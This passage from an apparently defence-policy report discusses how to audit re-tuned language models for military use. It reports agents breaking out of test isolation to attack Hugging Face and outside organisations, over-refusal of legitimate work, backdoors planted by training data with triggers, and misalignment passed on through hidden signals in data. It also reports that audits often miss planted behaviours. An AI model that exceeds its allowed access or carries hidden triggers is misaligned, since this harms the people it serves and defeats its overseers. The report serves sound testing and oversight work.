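| Security | 0.12% | 26.25% | 1.26% | 1.75% |

Narrow training can misalign larger models too. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised Llama 3.3 70B's rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports rates of 27% to 35% after narrow training on medicine, finance or sports. The studies used different questions and models, so these figures can't be used to rank the fields by danger.

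Researchers disagree about whether harmless data can cause the same problem. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that well-behaved training examples rarely caused it. But *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in this field, reports that 5.9% of coherent answers were judged misaligned in a model trained on unusual aesthetic preferences, and 4.5% in one trained on a taste for toilet humour. Those rates come from eight questions, with another model judging the answers. Betley and colleagues also warn that their own tests may not predict how much harm a model could do in practice.

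Even a low rate of malicious answers could matter to an army. If 1% of a planning assistant's answers were subtly malicious, an office that asked it 500 questions a week would get about five such answers each week.

### Remedies and their side effects

The two remedies in the table cut misalignment by about 95% on average. In the first, Kaczér and colleagues mixed an extra 5% of harmless general examples into the training data, choosing ones that an aligned model rated as much more probable than misaligned models did. The second, preventive steering, adds a pattern associated with malicious answers to the model's internal activity during training, so that training shifts the weights less in that direction. The researchers remove the pattern afterwards.

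The added examples had few drawbacks beyond some extra computing. The model still learned harmless tasks, and fewer of its answers to general questions were incoherent (11% to 15%, depending on the field) than after the harmful training alone (11% to 23%). Preventive steering, by contrast, interfered badly with training by reward. Ordinary reward training raised a smaller model's score on a mathematics test from 66% to 91%, but with steering at the strength used in the table, the score fell to 38%. Each figure in the table comes from a single run.

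Another approach penalises the model for moving away from its original answers. Training normally minimises the error on the examples, *E*. This method minimises

*E* + λ*D*

where *D* measures how far the model's predictions have moved from the original's, and λ sets how heavily that counts. It cut misalignment to between 0.4% and 2.2%. But the model then failed to learn a kind of arithmetic in which the symbols had swapped meanings. An army could run into the same problem with an abbreviation that means one thing to civilians and another to its gunners. The penalty didn't stop the model from learning to answer questions in Faroese, so the cost depends on the task.

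Other remedies have had mixed results. Betley and colleagues found no simple way to avoid the damage by stopping training early and still teach the task. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the pace of training and found no run that learned the task as well and stayed better aligned. Qi and colleagues added examples of refusals to the Alpaca data, and the rate of worst responses fell from 31.8% to 19.7% at best, still well above the original 5.5%. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) reports better results from a penalty that adapts during training. The penalty kept harmful responses close to the original level in five models trained entirely on harmful material, where ordinary training pushed them above 96%.

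A remedy that works in a short training run may fail in a longer one. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a published penalty that training had bypassed by the second pass through the data. The paper's own, stricter method remained effective for two passes. Repair after training is also possible but may be incomplete. Steering the misaligned Llama model towards honesty lowered its misalignment rate from 40.7% to between 20.8% and 24.2%.

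Armies that use language models to write their training examples have a further reason to re-test, because those examples can pass on misalignment that a reviewer would miss even after reading every one. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes training a model on number sequences that a misaligned model had written. The new model could still become misaligned after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

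### What to test again

An army can't repeat every test after every small edit, so it needs to decide beforehand which tests each kind of change requires.

| Change | Repeat in full | Repeat on a sample | Add |
|---|---|---|---|
| New instructions or documents | Attacks with planted text | The task test | Questions whose answers should now differ |
| New adapter or full re-tuning | The task test on fresh jobs, both sets of refusal questions, attacks, the search for hidden aims | Abilities outside the approved use | Unrelated questions in the format of the training examples, a backdoor scan of the new weights, attempts to extract any secrets in the data |
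| New base model | Everything, including the checks on origin | Nothing | A side-by-side trial with the old model |

Testing on a sample supports a weaker claim than running the full test. A run of 59 summaries without a failure would rule out a severe drop in performance, but it couldn't show that the failure rate was still below 1 in 100. Samples therefore suit small changes, or abilities that the approved use doesn't depend on.

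The tests include unrelated questions because of emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues found that all the models trained on insecure code gave more misaligned answers when asked to respond in the form of Python code, including some that had seemed normal when asked in ordinary prose. If an adapter has trained a tool to write in an army's report format, testers should ask for reports on leadership, money or medical problems as well as on enemy movements.

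The backdoor scan is needed because re-tuning gives a contractor, or someone who has tampered with the contractor's data, a chance to hide a backdoor in the model. Qi and colleagues built a model that gave the worst kind of response to 4.2% of harmful requests in an ordinary test, but to 63.3% when the prompt contained a trigger.

A force that buys a model somebody else has re-tuned may not know what changed. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) describes the buyer as choosing whether to use, block or patch the model with only an incomplete account of how the supplier trained it. The force therefore can't tell which tests it can skip, so it should treat the model as a new base model.

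### A paired comparison on 1,000 prompts

The most informative way to measure a change is to give the old and new versions the same prompts. Suppose testers use 1,000 prompts, and the old version fails on 20 and the new one on 35.

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passed | 955 | 25 |
| Old version failed | 10 | 10 |

The 955 prompts that both versions passed and the 10 that both failed say nothing about whether one version is better. The evidence lies in the other 35, of which re-tuning repaired 10 and broke 25. Models choose their words partly at random, so some prompts would switch even if nothing important had changed. In that case, about as many should switch in one direction as in the other. McNemar's test measures how far the two counts depart from an even split:

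(25 − 10)² / (25 + 10) = 225 / 35 = 6.43

If the versions were equally good, a value at least this large would occur about 1 time in 100 (*p* ≈ 0.01). An exact calculation gives *p* ≈ 0.017. Either way, the rise is unlikely to be chance. Treating the two runs as if they had used different prompts would ignore the pairing and give weaker evidence (*p* ≈ 0.04).

The test doesn't measure how much worse the new version is. The failure rate rose by 1.5 percentage points, from 2% to 3.5%, with a 95% range of about 0.3 to 2.7 points for the rise. An official who had set a limit of 3% beforehand would have to reject the new version or restrict its use, unless further training brought the rate down.

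A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that a change was harmless. If re-tuning had repaired 4 prompts and broken 11, failures would have risen from 20 to 27, but the test statistic would be only 3.27 (*p* ≈ 0.07). If fewer than six prompts switch between passing and failing, an exact test can't reach the usual 5% threshold, even if every switch is a new failure.

Testers should also read all the new failures. Suppose re-tuning fixed the answers to 20 prompts and broke the answers to 20 others. The total would stay the same and the test would give zero, but the tool would be much worse if the fixed failures were spelling mistakes and the new ones all left out civilian casualties.

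The contractor must not see the test prompts, and the final acceptance test needs fresh ones. If the contractor keeps re-tuning the model until its score on one set improves, that score gradually stops showing how well the model will do on new work.

### Different safeguards for military users

An army has to decide what its model should still refuse before anyone can count the model's failures. In September 2025, Mieke Eoyang, a former Pentagon official responsible for cyber policy, argued in Defense One's *Military AI needs guardrails* that military models still need safeguards, but different ones from civilian models. She accepts that discouraging users from killing people makes no sense in an army, but she worries that the model could be misused against the army itself. A foreign hacker with a stolen password would have access to the same model as its legitimate users. A disgruntled soldier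 could ask it how to get round security rules to sell secrets, and a model trained on military networks could give a novice knowledge that once took years to acquire.

Eoyang also worries about harm to users. She imagines someone guarding nuclear weapons who, after long conversations with chatbots, comes to believe that the world may be a simulation. She wants officials and companies to decide which requests a model should block, which it should redirect to a safer answer, and which should trigger an immediate alert to the user's commanders.

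Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has said the department will not use models that "won't allow you to fight wars", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. His AI strategy memo of 9 January 2026 calls for models free of vendors' usage policies that may limit lawful military uses (Department of War, 2026). Neither statement requires a model that never refuses, since a model could still refuse to help someone sell secrets, which isn't a lawful military use. The draft or signed contract language about "minimal refusal rates" comes closer to requiring that.

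The serious arguments for a model that always answers are all about refusals of legitimate work, which an army can measure and reduce. A refusal in combat could lead to deaths. A model often lacks the facts that make an attack lawful or unlawful, while commanders and their legal advisers can see them. An enemy could also exploit refusals by filling his messages with phrases that make an intelligence tool decline to summarise them. None of this is a reason to help an intruder, and a model that obeys everyone makes a stolen password more useful to one.

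Eoyang's alerts would be harder to get right than her argument suggests. As an invented example, suppose that 1 in 10,000 of GenAI.mil's 1.3 million users posed a real danger, and that a detector caught 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It would flag 117 dangerous users and about 13,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1 alert in 100 would identify a dangerous user. Sending every alert straight to a commander could ruin careers and teach soldiers to avoid the tool. Trained reviewers should see the alerts first, and the army should test the detector on staged cases before relying on it.

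Some safeguards also work better outside the model. If a clerk's job doesn't require network diagrams, the software around the model can withhold them whatever the clerk asks, so the model doesn't have to judge the clerk's motives.

### Replacing Claude on classified networks

In 2026 the Pentagon replaced Claude as a base model across its classified systems on a tight deadline. Claude had been the first model approved for them. On 3 March, after a dispute over limits on military use, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and gave the Pentagon six months to phase out its products, according to a Reuters report in Military Times, *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026).

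Maven used prompts and automated workflows that developers had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. To replace Claude, Palantir therefore had to rebuild parts of Maven as well as find another model, according to one source in Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software*. Elsewhere, staff stood to lose agents they had made for sifting data, and some went back to doing this by hand in Excel. Others delayed the switch because they expected the dispute to end and Claude to return.

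Estimates of the time needed varied widely. One contractor told Reuters that recertifying the affected systems could take months. Joe Saunders, head of the security contractor RunSafe, said certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported in early June that the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. According to Vincent, Emil Michael said on 10 September that Maven had moved "months ago". If that means by early July, Maven's change took at most about four months. In October a spokesperson said the department had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*.

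The speed could reflect good preparation or reduced testing. In his January memo, Hegseth had already told officials to accept one another's security approvals quickly, which would save time without necessarily losing any evidence. He also listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove, and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He wanted the latest models in use within 30 days of public release.

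A 30-day limit leaves time for small tests but not for very large ones. Four analysts could compare 299 summaries with their sources in a week. Supporting a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 would take 29,956 trials, which would occupy about 85 analysts for a full month, and the next model might arrive before they had finished. The memo's requirement for modular designs should make it easier to swap in a new model, but a successful swap doesn't show that the model works.

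Officials' and contractors' public claims about the results are mostly impressions. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Anthropic's model and found Grok far faster than both. Users can judge speed and style well, but they may never learn that a model left something out. In March, an IT contractor had told Reuters that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that the replacement had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*), but Palantir carried out the work on Maven and has an interest in calling it a success.

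None of these accounts gives Maven's error rate before or after the change, describes the tests the department repeated, or states the limit a new model had to meet. The Pentagon may have such results and keep them secret, and would have good reason to classify some details. It could still publish whether an independent team compared the models on the same past cases, and on how many. The phase-out period gave the department time to run both models side by side and act only on the old one's output.

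### Watching the system in use

Even the companies that make the strongest models have failed to foresee what their own agents would do. During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that roughly 700 of about 1,200 agents joined the attack, although the testers had meant to isolate them from one another. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company did not identify its agents as the likely attackers until 20 July, a week after the attack ended. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April, according to Anadolu Agency.

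All of these models were doing hacking exercises, so the cases are weak evidence of how a summarising tool would behave. They do show that skilled testers can misjudge both a model's behaviour and the barriers around it. The US government has responded partly in private, with secret safety measures that Tucker (2026) reported in August in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*. A June executive order also sets up a voluntary review of the most advanced models before their public release, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. That review can't cover a version that an army re-tunes later.

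Thales, which sells military AI systems, argues in *The harness, not the model* that the decisive part of such a system is what surrounds the model, including security, monitoring and human oversight. The argument has merit for agents, because a barrier outside the model can work regardless of what the model does. But no barrier can restore information that the model omits, such as a village left out of a summary.

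An army can begin by ensuring that it runs only the version it tested. Technicians record the fingerprints of the weights, instructions, filters and document index that passed the tests, and the software won't start if any of them differ. The system should also have only the permissions its job requires. A summarising tool needs to read one folder of reports and write to another, but it doesn't need to send messages, run programs or connect to other systems. An air gap keeps an agent off the internet, but without internal limits the agent could still reach everything else on a classified network.

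Logs should record each request, the passages the search program retrieved, the model's answer, the version that produced it and any correction by the user. If staff discover in June that an update in April made the tool drop dates, they can use the logs to find every affected summary and warn the people who received it. The logs also contain secrets, so they need the same protection as the reports.

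Someone also has to read the logs. Suppose analysts normally correct 5 serious errors in 500 summaries a week. If staff investigate whenever the weekly count reaches 12, chance alone will trigger an investigation about once in three and a half years. If the error rate triples, the count will reach 12 in about four weeks out of five. This works only while analysts keep noticing errors, because a falling count could mean either that the tool has improved or that people have stopped checking.

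People tend to check a system less carefully once it is usually right, a habit known as over-reliance. An analyst who reads 30 summaries a shift from a tool that errs once in 100 will go about three shifts between errors. Pressure to use AI may make this worse. One official told Vincent that staff may not bring in a product unless they have run it through AI at least once. That rule gives staff practice with the tool without requiring them to check its output.

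Managers can measure over-reliance by planting errors in the summaries, as testers did before approval. If analysts usually catch nine planted errors in ten, the chance that they would catch 12 or fewer out of 20 is about 4 in 10,000, so a month with that result means checking has slipped. Managers could then, for example, reduce workloads or have analysts write down a report's main points before they see the summary. Staff must remove the planted errors before a summary goes any further.

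Finally, the army needs to be able to return to the last version that passed its tests, which is called rollback. An official should decide beforehand what will trigger it, such as two weeks in a row above the error limit. Technicians need to keep the old weights together with their instructions and index, and practise the switch, because an old model may not work with new software. The older version may also have a security flaw that the update fixed. The vendor of a hosted model may have deleted the old version, and the Pentagon's staff couldn't return to Claude at all. An army that might lose a supplier needs a second model ready, with its own instructions and its own results on the same 1,000 prompts.

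## Legal review, licences and contract terms

A re-tuned model that has passed its tests still needs legal clearance before anyone uses it. Lawyers must decide whether the law of war requires a formal review, what else national policy requires, and whether the developer's terms allow the intended use. Those terms also affect the audit, because they determine what the buyer may test, change and keep.

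### Weapons reviews of general-purpose models

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit using it in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol, but the Pentagon's rules require legal reviews of its weapons.

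The treaty doesn't define "means or method of warfare", so each state has to decide whether the phrase covers software that only gives advice. A model that steers a missile is part of a weapon, unlike one that writes letters for a personnel office. A tool that nominates targets is harder to classify, because it influences attacks but destroys nothing itself, and a person approves each strike. Maps and radios also influence attacks, and reviewing every such aid would soon overwhelm an army's lawyers.

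Unlike a map, the tool proposes whom to attack. At the pace of the Iran campaign, one person working around the clock would have had about four minutes for each target, so the tool's proposal could easily become the decision. A reasonable test is whether the output normally affects who or what the force attacks, and how far people rely on it when they decide. Target nomination meets that test, and so does an intelligence summary if it goes to a targeting cell that never sees the original reports.

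The lawyer then asks whether using the tool as expected would break the law. The most relevant rule prohibits attacks with means that a force can't direct at a specific military objective. For a target-nomination tool, the lawyer needs to know how often it mistakes civilians for fighters, which conditions make this more likely, and what the officer sees before approving a strike. The law sets no acceptable failure rate, so even a very long test run without errors wouldn't settle whether the tool is lawful. Commanders must also do everything feasible to verify each target, and a tool that doesn't show its sources could make that harder even if it is usually right.

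General-purpose models complicate legal review because the same weights can write letters and rank targets. The review therefore has to cover a particular version of the model, along with its instructions, data sources and users, and where its output goes.

Re-tuning can call for a new review. The International Committee of the Red Cross's 2006 guide to weapons reviews covers weapons that a state modifies after an earlier review. An adapter that teaches a targeting tool to recognise a new type of vehicle is clearly such a modification, since it changes what the tool will propose. An adapter meant only to change the format of the tool's reports may also need review, because Betley and colleagues found that narrow training can alter a model's behaviour in unrelated areas. The lawyer therefore can't rely on the contractor's description of the training's purpose to decide whether a new review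 is needed.

Under a workable rule, the lawyer would see the paired comparison between the old and new versions every time the weights change. The tool would need a full new review if it gets a new use, gets a new base model, or makes more errors involving protected people or buildings. By that rule, the change of models in Maven called for a full new review of any part that proposes targets.

### National policy and the European exclusion

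The 25 January 2023 version of the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, defines them as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It does not ban them, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not specify which levels are appropriate.

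Under US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and before fielding. Exceptions include systems that defend a base or ship against incoming missiles under an operator's supervision. The directive also requires realistic testing, and new tests after changes to check that safety features still work. A substantial change to a weapon's algorithms, missions or targets can require a new approval.

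These rules largely don't apply to the language models most relevant to this report. A system that finds or ranks possible targets doesn't count as an autonomous weapon if a person selects the ones to attack. A target-nomination tool can therefore avoid the special approval even if officers accept nearly all its proposals. The directive is also department policy, so the department can rewrite it without asking Congress.

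The European Union's AI Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, with or without modification. The exclusion depends on the use, so if an army lends its summarising tool to a civilian police force, the Act can apply to the police's use of it. A European army must still obey the law of war and its own country's laws, but the Act sets no standard for testing military models and leaves that to national governments.

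A military buyer can still benefit indirectly from the Act, because developers that sell general-purpose models to civilians in the EU must publish a summary of their training content. An auditor can compare this summary with the vendor's answers, although it can't show whether 250 poisoned documents were in the data.

### What a licence can enforce

A permissive licence such as Apache 2.0, which covers Reflection's Beam, lets anyone use, alter and redistribute the weights for almost any purpose, including war. The developer can't revoke the licence for that version as long as the user keeps to its terms. The licence gives no warranty, so an army that finds a backdoor in weights it downloaded free will usually have little claim against the developer. The army can get a warranty only from a contractor that supplies and supports the model.

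Other open-weight licences restrict use. Llama's, for example, restricts military work. Such a licence normally ends if the user breaks its terms, and the user must then delete the weights, but the weights file contains no mechanism to enforce this.

To enforce a licence restriction, the developer must discover the breach and have a legal claim. Discovery is unlikely if the model runs on a classified network. Meta's critics learned of the Chinese tool ChatBIT only because its makers published a paper. Courts have enforced the conditions of open-source software licences through copyright, but it is uncertain whether copyright protects model weights, because a training program produces them rather than a human author. A contract claim may be possible against a company that accepted the licence.

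Even a developer with a valid copyright couldn't get a court order to stop the Pentagon from infringing it, because US law allows only a claim for money when the infringer is the federal government or a contractor acting with its authorisation. Enforcing a copyright against a foreign army would be harder still. Use restrictions therefore do little to restrain an adversary, and mainly affect contractors with civilian business to protect and governments that want to be seen obeying licences.

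With closed models, enforcement depends mostly on where the model runs.

| Arrangement | How the developer could learn of a forbidden use | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights, permissive licence | Few uses are forbidden | Very little |
| Open weights, restricted use | Leaks, published papers, a contractor's own statements | Sue a company, or refuse it later versions |
| Closed model in the vendor's cloud | The vendor's own monitoring | Block requests or close the account |
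| Closed model on a classified network | Whatever the customer discloses | Sue, or decline to supply the next version |

Once a closed model is on a classified network, the vendor has little more practical control over its use than the publisher of an open model. The conflict between Anthropic and the Pentagon was partly about this.

### Anthropic's two restrictions

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the mostly undisputed history. The Pentagon had used Claude Gov, Anthropic's line of models for national-security customers, since March 2025. The usage policy allowed work such as offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

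These two restrictions were purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of stopping a forbidden use. A monitoring program scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic couldn't read the scores and the program couldn't intervene. While the restrictions were in force, the Pentagon granted Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

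In autumn 2025, during talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake, and that AI allows surveillance of Americans that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

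The Pentagon's main objection was to a vendor having the final say. Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February that other vendors would never have a veto over the department. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, later said in a sworn statement that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception. The court saw this as an offer of flexibility, but Michael had reason to worry, because an officer in combat may have no time to call a company.

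Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would exclude it as a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly the day before the deadline. On the 27th, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

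On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, Section 3252 of Title 10 and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA). Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts, one in California and the other in Washington. The laws are worded differently, which helps explain why the courts reached opposite results.

### The California judgment

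Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The Pentagon's case for the designation relied on a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Hegseth announced the decision. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation.

Anthropic gave evidence, which went unanswered, that it can't access, alter or shut down a copy of Claude once it is on a Pentagon system, or read its users' prompts. The copy doesn't change by itself. To update it, Anthropic has to train a new model, and the Pentagon decides whether to install it. Cloud companies and the Pentagon first test each new model with prompts that imitate real work, and compare its answers with earlier results and with people's answers. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests.

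The government dropped the claim that Anthropic could interfere with a running model and argued instead that the company might secretly alter a future version before delivery. Lin replied that the Pentagon had given no evidence that its tests would miss such a change, and no reason to believe Anthropic would attempt it. The government also conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

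Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national-security system. Lin held that it is aimed at covert acts and doesn't cover a company that openly insists on contract terms. Hegseth had also skipped required steps. Nothing in the record showed that he had considered less drastic measures. The rules assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, the official negotiating with Anthropic.

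Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for public criticism, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. In his memo, Michael cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason for distrust. The day after the designation, he wrote to Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which is hard to reconcile with believing that the company was a saboteur. Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. Her judgment leaves the Pentagon free to choose another vendor.

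Thayer (2026), who sides with the government in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, agrees that courts may review national-security decisions. He objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential vendor keeps control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to buy from another vendor, which the judgment allows, but a poor reason to forbid a contractor's unrelated dealings with Anthropic. The government conceded that no statute authorised that ban.

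### The divided ruling in Washington

The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, was more cautious from the start. In April it declined to suspend the designation, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas said the model remained unpredictable and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Karen Henderson saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach", Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported.

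The court ruled two to one for the government on 25 September, in an opinion by Katsas. A law firm's summary on Mondaq explains how the majority distinguished the California case. FASCSA covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may sabotage a system, add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, so Anthropic's motives didn't matter.

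*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a critical account of the ruling by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the majority accepted that Anthropic might have no access to Claude after installation. The majority still held that the way the company had trained Claude could constrain military operations. On this reading, training can itself be a source of risk. The majority also relied on the possibility of updates.

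Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes two incidents that served as evidence: Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic's assertion that a possible operation would break its terms. Lin had earlier interpreted both events differently. In Lin's account, the agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. In the second incident, an unnamed executive questioned a use of Claude in a conversation with a contractor, and Amodei then told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

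The majority found that the Pentagon made the designation because Anthropic had refused a contract term, and saw no link to the company's public statements. The majority treated the lack of advance notice as harmless because a reply wouldn't have changed Hegseth's decision. Henderson dissented because she read FASCSA, like Section 3252, as requiring malicious intent.

The majority's point about training is technically sound. Refusals that a developer trains into a model are part of its weights and can persist even after full re-tuning, as they did in EdgeRunner 20B. But every developer shapes its model through training, so this is a stronger reason to test all developers' models than to exclude one developer's.

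Lin's ruling relied on the Pentagon's tests, but it doesn't establish that such tests would catch a hidden change. She was deciding a legal dispute about one company's conduct, and she had to accept evidence that nobody contradicted. AuditBench's investigator often missed planted behaviours even though it had been told there was something to find.

### What the rulings mean for contractors

Both rulings are in force because they concern different laws. Lin's order blocks the designation under Section 3252 and the wider ban on dealing with Anthropic. FASCSA still allows the Pentagon to exclude Anthropic's products from its contracts. The restriction covers work on Pentagon contracts to which officials have applied it. A contractor can generally still use Claude in an unrelated civilian business, according to Mondaq's summary, but should be able to prove that it keeps this use separate from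 the restricted work.

That proof requires knowing which models the contractor's and its subcontractors' tools contain. The kind of bill of materials that auditors need for backdoor checks would also provide this information. Steptoe reported on 19 October that the Pentagon had not yet posted the formal exclusion order it needs to apply the ban broadly.

More broadly, the decision may affect what vendors are willing to say. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, calls the precedent troubling in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer ask whether a logistics company would become a supply-chain risk by refusing to send staff into a war zone without protection. The government can reply that FASCSA still requires it to show that no less drastic measure was reasonably available. The strength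 of that reply depends on the courts' willingness to examine the evidence, and the majority was far more deferential than Lin.

For an auditor, the worst outcome would be vendors no longer disclosing what their models can't do reliably. Amodei's warning about lethal autonomous warfare was partly about Claude's failures, and buyers need that information. If such a warning can contribute to a company's exclusion, its competitors have a reason not to put their own doubts in writing.

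Anthropic asked on 13 October for a rehearing by the same judges or the full D.C. Circuit. It argues that the panel turned a law against hostile foreign suppliers into one that could reach every contractor. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the government urged the full court on 18 November to refuse, saying that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance. Full courts rarely grant such requests. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks this court probably will, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast, though the dissent and the conflict with California also help Anthropic.

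### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon as Anthropic's talks collapsed. In its published account, the company says it shares the aim of preventing mass domestic surveillance and AI-directed autonomous weapons. But the contract allows the models to be used for all lawful purposes. It bars them from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, and it cites Directive 3000.09, dated January 2023.

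One criticism is that a contract adds little if it forbids only what law and policy already forbid. Directive 3000.09 doesn't ban autonomous weapons, so a limit that depends on it doesn't either. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the rules as they stood at signing, so the Pentagon couldn't loosen the limit by rewriting the directive. Fixing the rules at that date doesn't make them any stricter.

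OpenAI relies more on technical control. Its filters, which run in the cloud, may let it detect and block a forbidden use. Anthropic's written restrictions were stricter, but it had no such way to detect and block forbidden uses of Claude Gov. Amodei told his employees that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater", according to a leaked memo that the California judgment describes. He was criticising a rival that had just won the business, and tests could settle how effective the filters are.

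If, as the D.C. Circuit reasoned, a vendor's ability to control a model is a supply-chain risk whatever the vendor's motives, OpenAI's live filters give it more such control than Anthropic had over an installed copy. The Pentagon evidently trusts OpenAI more, or objects less to its terms, but an auditor would still have to treat both companies as able to affect the system.

### Clauses that make an audit possible

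Lawful-use clauses and lists of forbidden uses do not give an auditor any rights. US purchasing rules have generally required agencies to accept commercial software on the terms offered to the public, provided those terms are lawful and meet the agency's needs. A buyer that wants further rights, including audit rights, has to write them into the contract.

| Subject | What the contract should provide | What can happen without it |
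|---|---|---|
| Testing | The buyer and its chosen auditors may test the exact configuration in use, repeatedly, and share the results across government | The vendor decides what outsiders examine and what they may report |
| Internals | Auditors may compute gradients, read activations and re-tune a test copy in a secure facility | The audit stops at questions and answers |
| Changes | The vendor gives notice of any change to weights, filters or instructions, and keeps the old version running until the new one passes | The test results describe a system that no longer exists |
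| Data and modification | The buyer controls its data, test prompts and adapters, and may hire another company to re-tune the model | The vendor trains on the test, or becomes the only possible bidder |
| Limits and refusals | The vendor lists its contractual limits, its filters and its trained refusals separately, with a procedure for exceptions | The two sides discover in a crisis that they disagree |
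| Continuity | The buyer may keep using the tested version for a fixed period after a dispute, withdrawal or bankruptcy | Staff must replace the model before they can test its successor |

The notice period for updates should match the time that testing takes, so 30 days would be enough only for the smaller tests. An urgent security fix may have to be installed sooner. The contract could then limit the updated tool to low-risk work until the tests are complete.

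Continuity needs a longer period, since certifying a replacement may take more than the six months the Pentagon allowed for Claude. A buyer could ask the vendor to deposit a copy of the weights with a trusted third party, which would release it if the vendor withdrew or failed. The buyer would also need the surrounding software and any expiring keys, or the copy might not run. The contract must also let a buyer who keeps a model continue testing it.

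The clause on limits addresses the problem behind the Anthropic dispute. A contractual ban leaves the model able to do the forbidden task, while a filter blocks the task from outside the model and a trained refusal is part of the weights. The buyer can test for filters and trained refusals, but can learn about a contractual ban only by reading the contract. If the vendor will allow exceptions, the two sides should agree on them before an operation, with a named official able to decide at once and a record kept for later review. This would address Michael's objection to telephoning a company during combat while keeping some outside check on the decision.

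Vendors have reasonable objections to some of these clauses. Access to internals increases the risk of theft, though this risk is smaller if auditors work on the buyer's premises. Keeping an old version in service costs money, which the buyer can cover, and may leave known flaws unrepaired. A buyer also needs fewer of these rights for a model that handles routine letters than for one that handles intercepted messages. If a vendor refuses a clause, the buyer at least learns before paying what it won't be able to check.

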